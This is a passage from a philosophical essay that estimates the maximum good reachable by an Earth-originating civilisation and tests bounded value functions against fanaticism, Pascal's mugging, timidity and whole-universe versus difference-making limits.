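Seeing no sign of other civilisations is not much reassurance either. Ord shows that a civilisation expanding at half the speed of light has already covered half the distance to us when its first light arrives. If it expanded at close to light speed, we would see it only shortly before it arrived. It could also stay hidden by delaying visible activity in each galaxy until the light could no longer reach anyone in its path.

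Competition might also waste resources if each side burned whole star systems to reach the next ones slightly sooner, which Hanson has called burning the cosmic commons. But a civilisation that wants to create happy lives could race for territory first and create the lives later. Instructions for creating them would add almost nothing to a probe's mass, and the race would end because the reachable region is finite. This strategy requires the civilisation to be patient and to keep a secure hold on the territory it has taken.

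Rival civilisations would matter most if dark energy faded. In an endless region where life had any chance of arising on each planet, other civilisations would eventually surround ours. Ord suspects that each would end up with a finite share, so E could be finite even if nothing limited how far we could travel.

### How much good a joule supports

Bostrom's figure for digital minds implies about 4 million joules per century-long life, or roughly one kilowatt-hour. In the biological estimate, a planet that intercepts as much sunlight as Earth supports a billion people, or 6 × 10^17 joules of sunlight per life. This difference in energy per life makes the digital total about 10^11 times larger. The remaining factor of 10^12 comes from capturing all the light of every star, for some thirty times as long. People living in artificial habitats could in principle gain most of that 10^12 without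 becoming digital.

Digital minds might use far less than a kilowatt-hour per life if their computers ran colder. At the present temperature of deep space, 2.7 kelvin, computers could do about 100 times as much computation per joule as at room temperature. After the universe had cooled for 500 billion years, they could do about 10^14 times as much, and at the lowest temperature the universe allows, 10^32 times as much. Physicists have cooled atoms to about 4 × 10^−11 kelvin, which is 10^19 times warmer than that minimum. Ord notes that other researchers have questioned whether waiting for the universe to cool is useful at all. A civilisation that waited would also have to store its fuel, since most stars would burn out in the meantime.

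Reversible computing could make waiting unnecessary. Landauer's minimum applies only to erasing information, and Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that a computer can in principle do any calculation without erasing anything, by then reversing its intermediate steps. Energy would then limit the computer's speed, and the total number of operations would depend on how long it ran. At the quantum limit that Lloyd used, the usable 2% of reachable matter could perform up to 3 × 10^119 operations in 30 billion years. At 10^27 operations per life, that is about 10^92 lives, almost as many as the coldest computers could support. But real machines make errors, and correcting them requires erasing information.

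The step from operations to wellbeing is harder to check than the steps before it, because nobody can measure how much happiness a given calculation contains. Minds designed to be happy might get much more wellbeing out of each operation than human minds do.

### Physics with no finite limit

In 1979 the physicist Freeman Dyson proposed a way to get infinite computation from a finite store of energy. A civilisation would think more and more slowly as the universe cooled, using less energy for each thought. The scheme needs structures that grow without limit and temperatures that keep falling. Constant dark energy prevents both, because nothing can go more than about 17.3 billion light years from home and still return, and the temperature can fall only so far. Ord thinks Dyson's scheme might just be possible if w rose permanently above −1/3.

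Dark energy could be an unlimited resource if its density is constant, because the total would then grow forever as space expands. If anyone could extract it, it would yield far more than any other source. No one knows how to do this, and the idea may make no physical sense.

More speculative possibilities include travel faster than light and the creation of new universes. Sandberg and Manheim exclude such cases by treating the speed of light as absolute and the limits of thermodynamics as unavoidable, and by considering a single universe. A great deal of evidence supports these assumptions, but not enough to justify complete certainty. For any proposed maximum of E, there is some chance that a civilisation could get slightly more.

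### A rough distribution

The table gives E as a number of lives, each as long and as good as a happy human life. The probabilities are judgements, and another informed person could reasonably double or halve most of them. They include a roughly two-thirds chance that digital minds can have wellbeing.

| E, in lives | Probability | What would put E in this range |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10^30 | 5% | Only biological lives count, and slow travel or close rivals confine them to a small region |
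| 10^30 to 10^47 | 30% | Only biological lives count, on planets or in artificial habitats across many galaxies |
| 10^47 to 10^62 | 40% | Digital lives count, and computers run between room temperature and that of deep space today |
| 10^62 to 10^95 | 18% | Digital lives count, and very cold or reversible computers work |
| Above 10^95, but finite | 5% | Reversible computers last for trillions of years, or new physics supplies more energy |
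| No finite limit | 2% | Dark energy fades and Dyson's scheme works, or known physics is wrong in some other way |

The median of E is around 10^53 lives. The mean is infinite because E has some chance, however small, of being infinite. Even without that possibility, a 5% chance of more than 10^95 lives puts the mean above 10^93, which is 10^40 times the median. Setting K from the mean would therefore base it almost entirely on the least likely cases.

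The evidence for those cases is also the weakest. Astronomers have counted galaxies and measured starlight, and DESI and Euclid will narrow the range for w. But no experiment has tested computers near 10^−30 kelvin, and dark energy's behaviour so far cannot establish what it will do over the next trillion years. The 2% for an unlimited E could as easily be 0.01% or 10%, and no available measurement would show which is closer.

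## The shape of the function and the gambles it accepts

An estimate of E sets the scale of a calibrated function but does not determine its shape. Value could rise in a straight line and stop rising at K, or it could start to flatten well before K and keep rising slowly far beyond it. Over the outcomes a civilisation could physically reach, the shape makes little difference, and every shape considered here ranks long shots almost as the total view does. The shapes differ much more over outcomes larger than K.

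### Four functions with the same limit

Let x be the amount of good in an outcome, counted from zero and excluding anything that would exist whatever we do. None of these four functions exceeds K.

| Name | Formula | Value at x = K/2 | Value at x = K | Value at x = 10K | Good needed to reach 99% of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard cut-off | min(x, K) | 0.5 K | K | K | 0.99 K |
| Ratio | x/(1 + x/K) | 0.333 K | 0.5 K | 0.909 K | 99 K |
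| Exponential | K(1 − e^(−x/K)) | 0.393 K | 0.632 K | 0.99995 K | 4.6 K |
| Adjustable, with k = 10 | x/(1 + (x/K)^k)^(1/k) | 0.49995 K | 0.933 K | almost exactly K | 1.25 K |

All four functions start with a slope of one, so the first unit of good adds one unit of value. That slope is only a choice of unit, but the ratio of the limit to the value of the first unit affects the ranking of gambles. In all four functions that ratio is K, so K is both the limit and the scale at which the function bends.

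If the world already contains K units of good, one more unit adds 0.25 units of value under the ratio function, 0.37 under the exponential, 0.47 under the adjustable function and none under the hard cut-off. At 10K, one more unit adds about 0.008 units under the ratio function and 0.00005 under the exponential.

The hard cut-off is the easiest of the four functions to calculate with, but it is also the least plausible. Under it, a world with a million times K happy lives is no better than a world with K, so there would be no reason to prefer the larger world even if physics turned out to allow it. Under the other three functions, more good is always better, though eventually by very little.

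The adjustable function comes from *The Saturation View*, MacAskill's draft for Forethought. He applies it separately to each kind of experience, not to the total amount of good, so near-copies of the same experience add less and less. The number k sets how sharply the function bends. At k = 1 it is the ratio function, and as k grows it approaches the hard cut-off. MacAskill points out that with k = 10, the function deviates from a straight line by only about one part in 10,000 halfway to the limit.

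He also notes that such a function might be nearly linear in ordinary cases either because its bend is sharp or because K is enormous compared with anything at stake. For choices about the present world, the size of K is enough to make the function nearly linear. If K is 10^35 lives, the estimate for biological people on planets, then the eight billion people now alive are less than one part in 10^25 of it. Even the ratio function, which bends earliest, is linear for practical purposes at that scale.

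### Long shots within physical reach

If K equals E and both are measured in galaxies, K is 20 billion. Suppose a civilisation can choose between one flourishing galaxy for certain and a gamble that either fills all of E with equally flourishing galaxies or leaves it with nothing. On the total view the prize is 20 billion times as good as the sure thing, so the two options are equally good when the chance of success is 5 × 10^−11.

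On the ratio function, filling E has a value of K/2, or 10 billion, and one galaxy has a value of almost exactly 1. Gambling on filling E is therefore as good as a guaranteed galaxy when the chance of success is 10^−10, double the probability required before. The table gives the same calculation for the other functions and for larger guaranteed outcomes.

| Sure option | Total view | Hard cut-off | Adjustable, k = 10 | Exponential | Ratio |
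|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One galaxy | 5 × 10^−11 | 5 × 10^−11 | 5.4 × 10^−11 | 7.9 × 10^−11 | 10^−10 |
| A tenth of E | 10% | 10% | 10.7% | 15.1% | 18.2% |
| Half of E | 50% | 50% | 53.6% | 62.2% | 66.7% |

A civilisation that used the ratio function should therefore stake a galaxy of happy people on a one-in-nine-billion chance of filling the affectable universe, a gamble that most people who dislike fanaticism would also dislike.

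The factor of two is a general ceiling. Take any sure good x and any larger prize y that is no bigger than E. On the ratio function the two are equally good when the chance of y is

p = (x/y) × (1 + y/K)/(1 + x/K).

On the total view, the required probability is x/y. The bounded function multiplies this by the remaining factor, which is largest when x is tiny and y is as large as possible. The factor is then 1 + E/K, which is 2 if K equals E. For it to reach a thousand, K would have to be about a thousandth of E.

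The limit also sets a minimum chance of success below which a gamble is not worth taking for any prize, even a physically impossible one. A sure good x beats every gamble whose chance of success is below v(x)/K. For one galaxy this minimum is 5 × 10^−11, so no prize, however large, can justify giving up a galaxy for a one-in-a-trillion chance. But the minimum falls in proportion to the size of the sure good, and for a single human life it is extremely small.

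### Common-sense utopia and a lower limit

Forethought's essay on the long-run future describes one of the choices that make people want a limit. The sure option is Common-sense utopia, the society of a hundred billion free and happy people, which in this case never spreads beyond our solar system. The gamble has a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, one at least 90% as good as the best humanity could feasibly achieve. Otherwise humanity goes extinct.

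If K equals E, the calibrated function gives a 0.001% chance of a near-best future a far higher expected value than a certain Common-sense utopia. Forethought puts the number of stars within reach at 10^22. If Common-sense utopia counts as one solar system's worth of good and a near-best future as nine-tenths of E, the ratio function gives the utopia a value of 1 and the near-best future a value of about 4.7 × 10^21. A 0.001% chance of the near-best future then has an expected value of 4.7 × 10^16. Taking this gamble seems mad, and it is one of the examples that motivate having a limit, but a limit at the scale of E does not rule it out.

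The verdict would reverse only if K were below about 100,000 solar systems, which is one part in 10^17 of E. At that threshold, the value of the near-best future would be close to 100,000, so a 0.001% chance of it would be worth about one utopia.

An even lower limit would fit the common reaction better. Suppose K is a single Common-sense utopia. On the ratio function, one such society is then halfway to the limit, and everything else in the affectable universe could at most double that value. A guaranteed utopia therefore beats any gamble with a 50% or lower chance of success, however large the prize.

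The low limit also gives odd results for outcomes that a civilisation could really bring about. A thousand flourishing solar systems for certain has a value of 0.999 K, while a 99% chance of all 10^22 has an expected value of 0.99 K, so the certain outcome ranks higher. A civilisation that followed this ranking would turn down a 99% chance of ten billion billion times as much good to avoid a 1% risk. With K equal to E, the gamble's expected value is about 5 × 10^18 times the value of the certain outcome.

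Under the low limit, even extreme waste also loses almost no value. If a civilisation spread across all 10^22 stars and made good use of only one in a million, it would still have 10^16 flourishing solar systems and be within one part in 10^16 of the limit. With K equal to E, the same civilisation would have about two millionths of the value of the best future. Forethought calls a view "fussy" if few of the futures we might stumble into are close in value to the best one, and "easygoing" if many are. The calibrated function is fussy about scale. A future needs a third of E to be half as good as one that uses all of E, compared with half of E on the total view.

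So a single limit cannot satisfy both kinds of intuition. A limit low enough to rank Common-sense utopia above a 0.001% gamble makes most of the reachable universe nearly worthless, but raising it enough to give the reachable universe significant value makes the gamble the better option.

### The devil's deals again

The devil's deals look much more favourable under the calibrated function. In this example, the devil offers whole happy lives instead of years, starting from one life for certain, and the value function is the ratio function with K set to 10^35 lives.

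1. After n trades the ticket has a 0.999^n chance of giving 10^n lives.
2. The next trade is an improvement if 0.999 × v(10^(n+1)) is greater than v(10^n).
3. For the ratio function, this comes down to 10^n being less than 899 K.
4. After 37 trades the ticket is good for 100 K, so the 38th trade is worth making. After 38 it is good for 1,000 K, and the 39th is not.

The holder stops with a 96% chance of 10^38 lives. Another tenfold increase would raise the value of the prize from 0.9990 K to 0.9999 K. This 0.09% gain is slightly too small to make up for losing 0.1% of the probability.

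| Function | K, in lives | Trades accepted | Chance that the last ticket works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard cut-off | 10^35 | 35 | 96.6% |
| Exponential | 10^35 | 36 | 96.5% |
| Adjustable, k = 10 | 10^35 | 36 | 96.5% |
| Ratio | 10^35 | 38 | 96.3% |
| Ratio | 10^58 | 61 | 94.1% |
| Ratio | 10^93 | 96 | 90.8% |

Neither the shape of the function nor the huge uncertainty about E matters much here, because each extra factor of ten in K permits only one more trade, which removes 0.1% of the probability of winning the prize. Someone who put K at 10^93 because cold digital minds might be possible would still have a 91% chance of winning it after all the trades.

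This result depends on the terms the devil offers. Suppose he instead divides the probability by nine each time he multiplies the prize by ten. Every trade still raises the expected number of lives, by 11%, so the total view again recommends trading forever. With K at 10^35, someone using the ratio function would accept 34 of these trades. They would have given up one guaranteed life for a chance of about one in 3 × 10^32 of getting 10^34 lives, and would almost surely get nothing.

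The function does not penalise low probability in itself. Trading stops when the prizes approach K, and the probability left by then depends on how much is given up in each trade. In the original story, each trade reduced the probability only slightly.

### Muggers who stay below the limit

A mugger is in effect a devil who asks his victim to give up a great deal of probability. Suppose he asks for one unit of good and promises a payoff near the limit, K. The expected payoff is roughly p × K, where p is the victim's credence that he will deliver. If K is 10^35 units, handing over the unit has the higher expected value whenever p is above about 10^−35, which is roughly the chance that a fair coin lands heads 116 times in a row.

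The limit offers some protection, because a victim whose credence is 10^−36 is safe from every promise, however large. But few people could defend a credence that low in anything a stranger tells them. They would need extraordinary confidence in their understanding of the world, including confidence that their reasoning contains no mistake.

Bostrom's Pascal would not be safe from the mugger, who promised him 10^18 happy days. Pascal's credence in that promise was one in 10 quadrillion, or 10^−16. The promised days amount to about 3 × 10^13 lives of a century each, a tiny fraction of 10^35. If Pascal valued his own happy days the same as anyone else's and used a calibrated function, the bend would lower his expected gain of nearly 100 days by less than one part in 10^21, and he would still hand over his wallet. The mugger could even have asked for more, since at that credence a promise close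 to the limit would be worth up to 10^19 lives, over a billion times the number of people now alive.

Pascal would refuse every such offer at his stated credence only if the limit were below 10^16 happy days, or about 270 billion century-long lives. The hundred billion inhabitants of Common-sense utopia would live that many days in under three centuries. If a utopia lasting a billion years has half the maximum value, the limit is therefore far too high to make Pascal refuse every such offer.

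Bostrom's mugger claimed magical powers, but the mugger in Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* makes a promise that needs no magic. In a pub, he tells a descendant of Pascal that a secret organisation is about to release a plague that will wipe out humanity. He says the brewery that makes the local beer also develops vaccines and is £2 short on the electricity bill for its vaccine plant, so humanity will survive if the descendant buys him a pint.

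Pascal gives the plague a one-in-a-billion chance of being real and, if it is, gives the story about the brewery a one-in-a-million chance of being true. The combined chance is one in a quadrillion. But Earth could stay habitable for another billion years, with perhaps a billion people alive at a time, so around ten quadrillion future lives are at stake, and the pint saves ten lives in expectation. Pascal then objects that humanity has a 99% chance of dying out later anyway. This cuts the expected benefit to a tenth of a life, which is still well worth the price of a beer.

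Ten quadrillion lives is 10^16, so with K at 10^35 the value function is linear to one part in 10^19 over everything this mugger promises. Lowering the limit to a plausible level would not let Pascal refuse either. Balfour puts a life at about 20,000 days. If losing the pint is as bad for Pascal as losing one happy hour, then at his first estimate of the probability he could refuse only if the limit were below about two billion lives, a quarter of the world's present population.

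Calibrating the function does not affect the mugger's final argument, which is that Pascal will now meet the same problem everywhere. For example, driving to one shop instead of another changes the risk of colliding with a diplomat on the way to sign a peace treaty. Pascal invents an equally silly story in favour of the other shop and proposes to treat the risks as equal. The mugger replies that they are very unlikely to be exactly equal, and that with so many lives at stake, even the smallest difference determines which shop to choose.

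Someone who favours calibration can accept all this and reply that Pascal's credences are wrong. A stranger's story about a brewery is hardly evidence of anything, and one in a quadrillion may be far too high. But someone whose value function has no limit can give the same reply, because muggers also fail on the total view if small credences in big promises fall fast enough as the promises grow. The calibrated function only requires credences to keep falling until the promise reaches K, and to stay below 1/K after that. This is a modest advantage, and it doesn't apply to muggers who promise less than K.

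### Finite expectations from heavy tails

The limit helps more with problems that involve infinite or undefined expected values. With K at 10^35, a St Petersburg gamble that pays 2, 4, 8 or more happy lives is worth only about 116 lives on the ratio function. Doubling K adds one life to that value, because one more possible outcome then counts almost in full.

Uncertainty about E creates a similar problem, because the rough distribution given above has an infinite mean. Suppose K is at the median, 10^53 lives, a civilisation is certain to fill whatever E turns out to be, and the probability in each range is spread evenly over its orders of magnitude.

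- The 35% of cases in which E is below 10^47 add almost nothing to the expected value.
- The 40% between 10^47 and 10^62 add about 0.24 K.
- The 25% above 10^62, including the cases with no limit, add about 0.25 K.

The expected value is 0.49 K. The 2% chance of an unlimited E no longer matters much. Lowering it to 0.01% gives 0.48 K, and raising it to 10% gives 0.53 K.

If the value function is unbounded, this problem may affect every choice anyone makes. Wilkinson (2022), in *The unexpected value of the future*, argues that the expected total value of humanity's future is undefined, even if infinite outcomes are impossible. Humanity might spread into clusters so isolated that a disaster in one cannot reach the others. If each cluster has some chance of dying out but is at least as likely to found another, extinction everywhere becomes less and less likely as clusters multiply.

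In the simplest version of this model, the probability density of a total value v falls only as 1/v^1.5, which is too slow for the average to be finite. The value could also be negative, if the average life is miserable, so the expectation combines an infinite positive part with an infinite negative part and is undefined. Expected value theory then cannot rank any two options. It doesn't imply that saving a child now is better than doing nothing, or even that Sugar Puffs and Frosties are equally good for breakfast when neither affects the future.

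Clusters may not be able to multiply for ever, especially if dark energy stays constant. Wilkinson grants this, but the overall expectation is undefined if there is any probability above zero that the model is right. A value function bounded both above and below solves the problem. Wilkinson treats this as a surprising argument for sensitivity to risk, but also proposes an extension of expected value theory in which every unit of good still counts equally.

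Even when the expected value is finite, it can depend almost entirely on outcomes that will almost certainly not happen. If we consider only the good half of such a distribution, and the chance of more than x happy lives is 1/√x, the mean number of lives is infinite. With K at 10^35, the expected value on the ratio function is (π/2) × √K, or about 5 × 10^17 lives. About 94% of this comes from futures with more than 10^33 lives, which have a combined probability of 3 in 10^17. Making K a hundred times larger also makes the expected value ten times larger.

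### Refusals beyond the bend

The problems with timidity appear at the other end of the scale, where outcomes are already near the limit. Timidity implies that a slight fall in the chance of an enormous payoff can outweigh any increase in its size. This may not seem so bad, since a slight chance of losing something enormous is a serious matter. Beckstead and Thomas respond with a raffle in which the possible loss is small as well as unlikely.

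The raffle has a 10% chance of producing a golden ticket, which sets off a mechanism that saves 1,000 lives. Suppose the mechanism is changed to save 10,000 lives, but with a 1% chance of failing and saving only 999. The raffle now has a 9.9% chance of saving ten times as many people and a 0.1% chance of saving one fewer, which is surely an improvement. A second change of the same kind raises the 10,000 to 100,000 and lowers the 999 to 998. After 1,000 such changes, the mechanism saves 10^1,003 lives when it works and nobody when it fails.

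If every change is an improvement and betterness is transitive, then a 9.9% chance of saving that vast number is better than a 10% chance of saving 1,000. A timid theory must deny this for some starting number. So it must hold that, at some step, no increase in the likelier payoff makes up for a small reduction in a payoff 99 times less likely.

With K at 10^35, the calibrated function gives the sensible answer for 1,000 lives. The original raffle is worth 100 lives and the final one nearly 10^34. The trouble starts with much larger prizes. Let the first mechanism save 10^37 lives, which is 100 K, and let each change multiply the main prize by ten while reducing the prize after a failure by a thousandth of 10^37. On the ratio function:

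- The first five changes are improvements. The main prize is then 10^42 lives, and the prize after a failure is 9.95 × 10^36.
- The sixth would reduce the prize after a failure to 9.94 × 10^36. Weighted by its 0.1% probability, that loss is worth 9.91 × 10^26 units of value.
- Raising the main prize from 10^42 all the way to the limit, weighted by its 9.9% probability, would gain only 9.90 × 10^26.

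So the sixth change makes things worse, whatever the size of the new main prize. The only reason seems to be the shape of the curve.

The shape of the function determines how large a prize must be before such refusals begin. Once a prize has 99% of the limiting value, no larger prize is worth a 1% relative reduction in the probability of winning. A prize reaches that level at 99 K on the ratio function, 4.6 K on the exponential, 1.25 K on the adjustable function with k = 10, and 0.99 K on the hard cut-off, which is within E if K equals E. With a gradual bend, the refusals begin only at prizes far larger than anything physically attainable, but value starts to flatten earlier, so half of E already counts for less than it does on the total view.

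Shape matters even more in another of Beckstead and Thomas's examples, which involves a fair coin toss. On heads, option A gives 10^10 years of happy life and option B gives 10^80. On tails, A gives an hour of misery and B gives an hour and one second. If the value of 10^10 happy years is already extremely close to the function's limit, the extra second of misery outweighs the extra happy years, and A is better. Beckstead and Thomas regard this as absurdly risk-averse.

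With K at 10^35 happy years, B is far better on all four functions, because 10^10 years is nowhere near the limit. Bringing back the problem requires increasing the smaller prize. Suppose that a second of misery is as bad as a second of happiness is good. On the exponential function, a prize of about 10^37 years is close enough to the limit for the extra second to outweigh any further gain. On the ratio function, the prize must be about 3 × 10^77 years. The required prizes differ by a factor of about 10^40, even though the two functions give values within a factor of two of each other for everything attainable.

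How strongly these results count against a calibrated function depends partly on how much one trusts intuitions about prizes that known physics rules out. If K equals E and the function bends gradually, every prize in the difficult cases is many times larger than anything a civilisation could create. A low limit leads to the same refusals even when the prizes are achievable. For example, if K is one Common-sense utopia, a 10% chance of a hundred flourishing solar systems is better than a 9.9% chance of all 10^22.

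## Whether the limit applies to the whole universe or to our contribution

A calibrated function supports different choices depending on which good it counts. If it counts only the good that a civilisation from Earth creates, the total starts at zero and reaches the bend when the civilisation fills E. If it counts all the good in the universe, past lives and distant civilisations may have used up most of the limit before we do anything.

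A whole-universe limit caps the value of everything that exists, whoever caused it, while a difference-making limit caps the value of the difference that we, or our civilisation, make. The background is all the good and bad that exists whatever we do. If it contains an amount of good B and we add x, a whole-universe limit applies the bounded function v to B + x, and a difference-making limit applies v to x alone.

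Many people accept separability, the principle that background lives, which a choice doesn't affect, should not alter which option is better. The total view satisfies it for known outcomes, because the background lives add the same sum to both sides of any comparison. So does a whole-universe limit, since v always rises with the total. But a whole-universe limit can violate separability for gambles, because the size of B can change how much risk is worth taking.

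### A background far larger than E

Forethought argues that a whole-universe limit would make almost no practical difference. The observable universe is a tiny part of the whole, which could be infinite, so there are probably vast numbers of civilisations we can never affect. Everything humanity could ever do would then change the total value by only a minute proportion. A smooth curve is almost straight over a short enough stretch, so each unit of good we add would count nearly equally, much as it does on the total view.

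To test this, suppose K equals E and the background is a million times E. The table gives the probability of filling all of E that would be exactly as good as filling half of E for certain.

| Function | No background | Background of a million E |
|---|---|---|
| Total view | 50% | 50% |
| Ratio | 66.7% | 50.00003% |
| Adjustable, k = 10 | 53.6% | 50.0001% |
| Exponential | 62.2% | 62.2% |
| Hard cut-off | 50% | All options are equally good |

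The ratio function behaves as Forethought predicts. Adding x to the background raises its value by

x × K² / ((K + B)(K + B + x)).

When B is a million times K, the last bracket hardly changes as x goes from zero to K, so the increase is proportional to x to within one part in a million. Each unit is worth about a trillionth of what it would be worth in an empty universe. But that reduction applies to every option, so the options rank almost exactly as they do on the total view.

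The exponential function gives the same answer with the background as without it. The reason takes three lines.

1. For any B and x, v(B + x) = K − K × e^(−B/K) × e^(−x/K).
2. If B is fixed, or uncertain but independent of x, the expected value of an option is K − K × b × m, where b is the average of e^(−B/K) and m is the average of e^(−x/K).
3. Since b is positive and the same for every option, the best option is the one with the smallest m, whatever the background.

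A background of a million E makes b about 10^−434,294, which shrinks every difference in value enormously but leaves the ranking alone.

Forethought's argument fails here because a stretch of a curve looks straight only if the slope barely changes along it. On the exponential curve, the slope falls by 63% over every stretch of length K, wherever the stretch starts. On the ratio curve, it falls by only two parts in a million over such a stretch once the total is a million K. The exponential curve would look straight to us only if K were much larger than E, for example if someone set K from the contents of the whole universe.

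Russell uses a function of the exponential form to show that a bounded value function can ignore any fixed background, provided that no outcome is bad. (It has no lower limit, so it runs into trouble with suffering.)

### Doubt about whether anyone else exists

The ratio function is nearly linear only if we are also almost certain that the background is huge. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the rest of the universe is empty and a 99% chance that it contains a million E. A unit of good counts about a trillion times as much in the empty universe as in the full one, so the comparison between options depends almost entirely on the 1% case. A guaranteed half of E is then again worth as much as a 66.7% chance of filling E. For the function to be nearly linear in practice, our credence in an empty universe has to be well below one in a trillion.

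Nobody has evidence that strong. So if K equals E and the curve is smooth and flattens like the ratio function, a limit on the value of the whole universe would usually lead to the same choices as a limit on the value of the difference we make, because of a possibility that the decision-maker may think very unlikely.

Beckstead and Thomas describe a more disturbing effect of the same kind. In their imaginary Utopia, life is extremely good, and historians have reasonable evidence that it was good in the past too. But they can't quite rule out that an earlier generation faked the records to hide a horrible past. One policy would modestly benefit everyone alive if the official history is true. Another would give a similar benefit to only a few people, and only if the records were faked. A bounded function can favour the second policy if a good past would already have brought the world close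 to the limit.

For a calibrated function, distant civilisations could have this effect to an extreme degree, but Utopia's own history could not, since nothing that began on Earth can produce much more than E. Suppose there is a 99.9% chance that distant civilisations contain 10 E of good and a 0.1% chance that they do not exist. On the exponential function, a benefit counts about 22,000 times as much if they do not exist. An action that helps 1,000 people only if we are alone is then better than one that helps 20,000 people only if we are not.

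The three-line derivation doesn't prevent this, because it requires the background to be independent of what each option achieves, and these policies succeed in different states of the background.

### Distant lives that exist when we succeed

Beckstead and Thomas's main case against whole-universe limits also depends on such a connection. They compare three prospects, in all of which some number of happy lives exist in another galaxy with probability p. In A, we create nobody. In B, we have a tiny chance, q, of creating some lives here. In C, we have the larger chance p of creating far more lives here, but only if the distant lives exist.

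The table adapts the case to a calibrated function with K equal to E.

| Prospect | Probability 10% | Probability 10^−13 | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 55 E far away | Nothing | Nothing |
| B | 55 E far away | A trillionth of E here | Nothing |
| C | 55 E far away and E here | Nothing | Nothing |

Compared with A, C offers a trillion times as much good as B does, with a trillion times the probability. It seems obviously better. But the exponential function ranks B above C:

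- B adds 10^−13 × 10^−12 K, or 10^−25 K, to the expected value of A.
- C adds 10% × e^(−55) × 0.63 K, or about 8 × 10^−26 K.

The ratio function gets this case right, because C adds about 3 × 10^−5 K. It would make the same mistake only if the distant galaxies contained about a trillion E. So although an independent background does not affect the exponential function at all, a background correlated with our own success affects it much more than it affects the ratio function.

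There are realistic reasons to expect the value that exists regardless of what we do to be larger when we can achieve more. If simulated minds can be happy, or if very cold computers work, a civilisation from Earth could create far more good, and so could every other civilisation. A limit on the value of the whole universe would therefore probably discount our achievements most heavily in the states where we have most to gain.

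Beckstead and Thomas allow that modest violations of separability might be acceptable, but object to extreme ones. Russell replies that separability cannot be true in full generality, so intuitions that rely on it deserve less trust. His proof uses the principle of stochastic dominance, according to which one option is better than another if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching every level of good, and a higher chance of reaching some level.

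Russell starts with a St Petersburg gamble, W, that pays 2, 4, 8 or more happy lives. Two other gambles, X and Y, have the same chances of paying one life fewer: 1, 3, 7 or more. W therefore dominates both. By separability, a W here and another W in a distant galaxy are together better than X here and Y there. But an extra coin flip can decide which of X and Y pays a single life, while the other pays twice W's result minus one. X and Y then always add up to two Ws, so together they can't be worse than the two Ws. If the number of happy lives is all that matters, separability and stochastic dominance are inconsistent.

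This is a reason to doubt separability for gambles with infinitely many possible outcomes. It is a weaker reason to accept that B is better than C, since B and C have only three possible outcomes each. Russell acknowledges that a version of separability for gambles with finitely many outcomes is consistent with stochastic dominance, but he doubts there is a good reason to accept that version without accepting the full principle.

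He also proves that the finite version leads to fanaticism if we add stochastic dominance and an assumption he calls Compensation. Under Compensation, enough extra good far away can always make up for a loss of good here, and vice versa. Anyone who accepts stochastic dominance and wants a limit must therefore either let distant lives affect our choices or deny that good here and good far away are fully interchangeable.

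### How large the background is

Tarsney and Thomas (2024) show in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* that large backgrounds have a similar effect on many other theories that violate separability. Under average utilitarianism, for instance, the value of a world is its average wellbeing. Adding m people with average wellbeing w to a background of Z people with average wellbeing c changes the overall average by m(w − c)/(Z + m). When Z is much larger than m, this is almost exactly m(w − c)/Z, which is proportional to the number of people added. Average utilitarianism then agrees with a critical-level theory, on which each new life counts for the amount by which its wellbeing exceeds c.

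Tarsney and Thomas prove the same convergence for "variable value" views, which multiply average wellbeing by a bounded function of population size. Several egalitarian theories converge on views that give extra weight to the worse off, but a theory that gives geometrically shrinking weight to better-off people ends up giving absolute priority to the worst off.

To illustrate the practical effect, they ask how much the present generation should give up to prevent a catastrophe that would eliminate 10^17 future lives. The present generation has 10^10 people with a wellbeing of 1, the future people would have a wellbeing of 2, and background wellbeing averages zero. Under average utilitarianism, giving up 2% of present wellbeing is worthwhile for the following reductions in risk.

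| Background population | Reduction in risk that justifies the sacrifice |
|---|---|
| None | 1 percentage point |
| 10^13 | 5 in a million |
| 10^20 | 1 in a billion |

With the largest background, average utilitarianism agrees almost exactly with the corresponding critical-level theory.

Backgrounds of these sizes are realistic. About 10^11 humans have ever lived. Tarsney and Thomas estimate that at least 10^11 wild mammals are alive at any time and that a tenth of them die each year, which gives 6.6 × 10^17 mammals since the dinosaurs died out. The same method gives 5 × 10^20 vertebrates over the past 500 million years. Even if each mammal counts for a fiftieth of a human, the mammals are equivalent to about 10^16 humans, and weighting them by lifespan and number of cortical neurons leaves about 10^13.

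These numbers are tiny compared with E. If K is 10^35 lives, all the vertebrates that ever lived would amount to less than one part in 10^14 of K, even if each counted as a happy human. Only life elsewhere could bring the total near the point where the value function bends.

The whole universe is at least 154 times as large as the part we can reach, according to measurements that Tarsney and Thomas cite. If life arises independently in many places, at least 99% of it should be beyond our reach. A background of 153 E would lower the ratio function's answer in the half-of-E gamble from 66.7% to 50.2%. But Tarsney and Thomas say that whether those regions contain anyone is entirely speculative.

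If an infinite universe contained infinitely many happy lives, its value would already be at a whole-universe limit and nothing could raise it further. Tarsney and Thomas suggest comparing only the finite parts that differ between options, using whichever theory the view approaches as the background grows. The ratio function approaches the total view. The exponential function ranks options the same way for every finite background, so the natural extension keeps that ranking and the function's curvature.

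### Ancient Egypt

The best-known objection to letting the background matter comes from Jeff McMahan and Derek Parfit, who directed it at average utilitarianism. They thought it would be very strange if a policy choice today, such as whether to encourage larger families, depended on how well people lived in ancient Egypt.

A whole-universe limit avoids the simplest form of this objection, because it still makes more happy lives always better, however the Egyptians fared. In everyday choices, a larger background also reduces the value of benefits and costs by almost the same proportion, so it does not change which option is best. Saving a thousand people is better than saving a hundred, even if both add very little to the value of the universe.

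The Egyptians' wellbeing can affect how we evaluate large gambles, but the effect is tiny with a calibrated function. If K is 10^35 lives, a million extra happy Egyptians would change the ratio function's 66.7% threshold by less than one part in 10^29. Past lives matter more if the limit is low. A Common-sense utopia lasting a billion years contains about 10^18 century-long lives. If K were that low and each past animal had even a hundredth of a happy human's wellbeing, Earth's vertebrates alone would already have taken the total above K.

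The objection is just as strong if we replace Egypt with distant galaxies. Suppose we must choose between half of E for certain and a 60% chance of all of E. On the ratio function, the sure option is better if we are alone, but the gamble is better if we know that distant civilisations contain a million E. Those civilisations will never interact with us, and our own prospects are the same in both cases. It is hard to see why learning about them should make us more willing to risk extinction.

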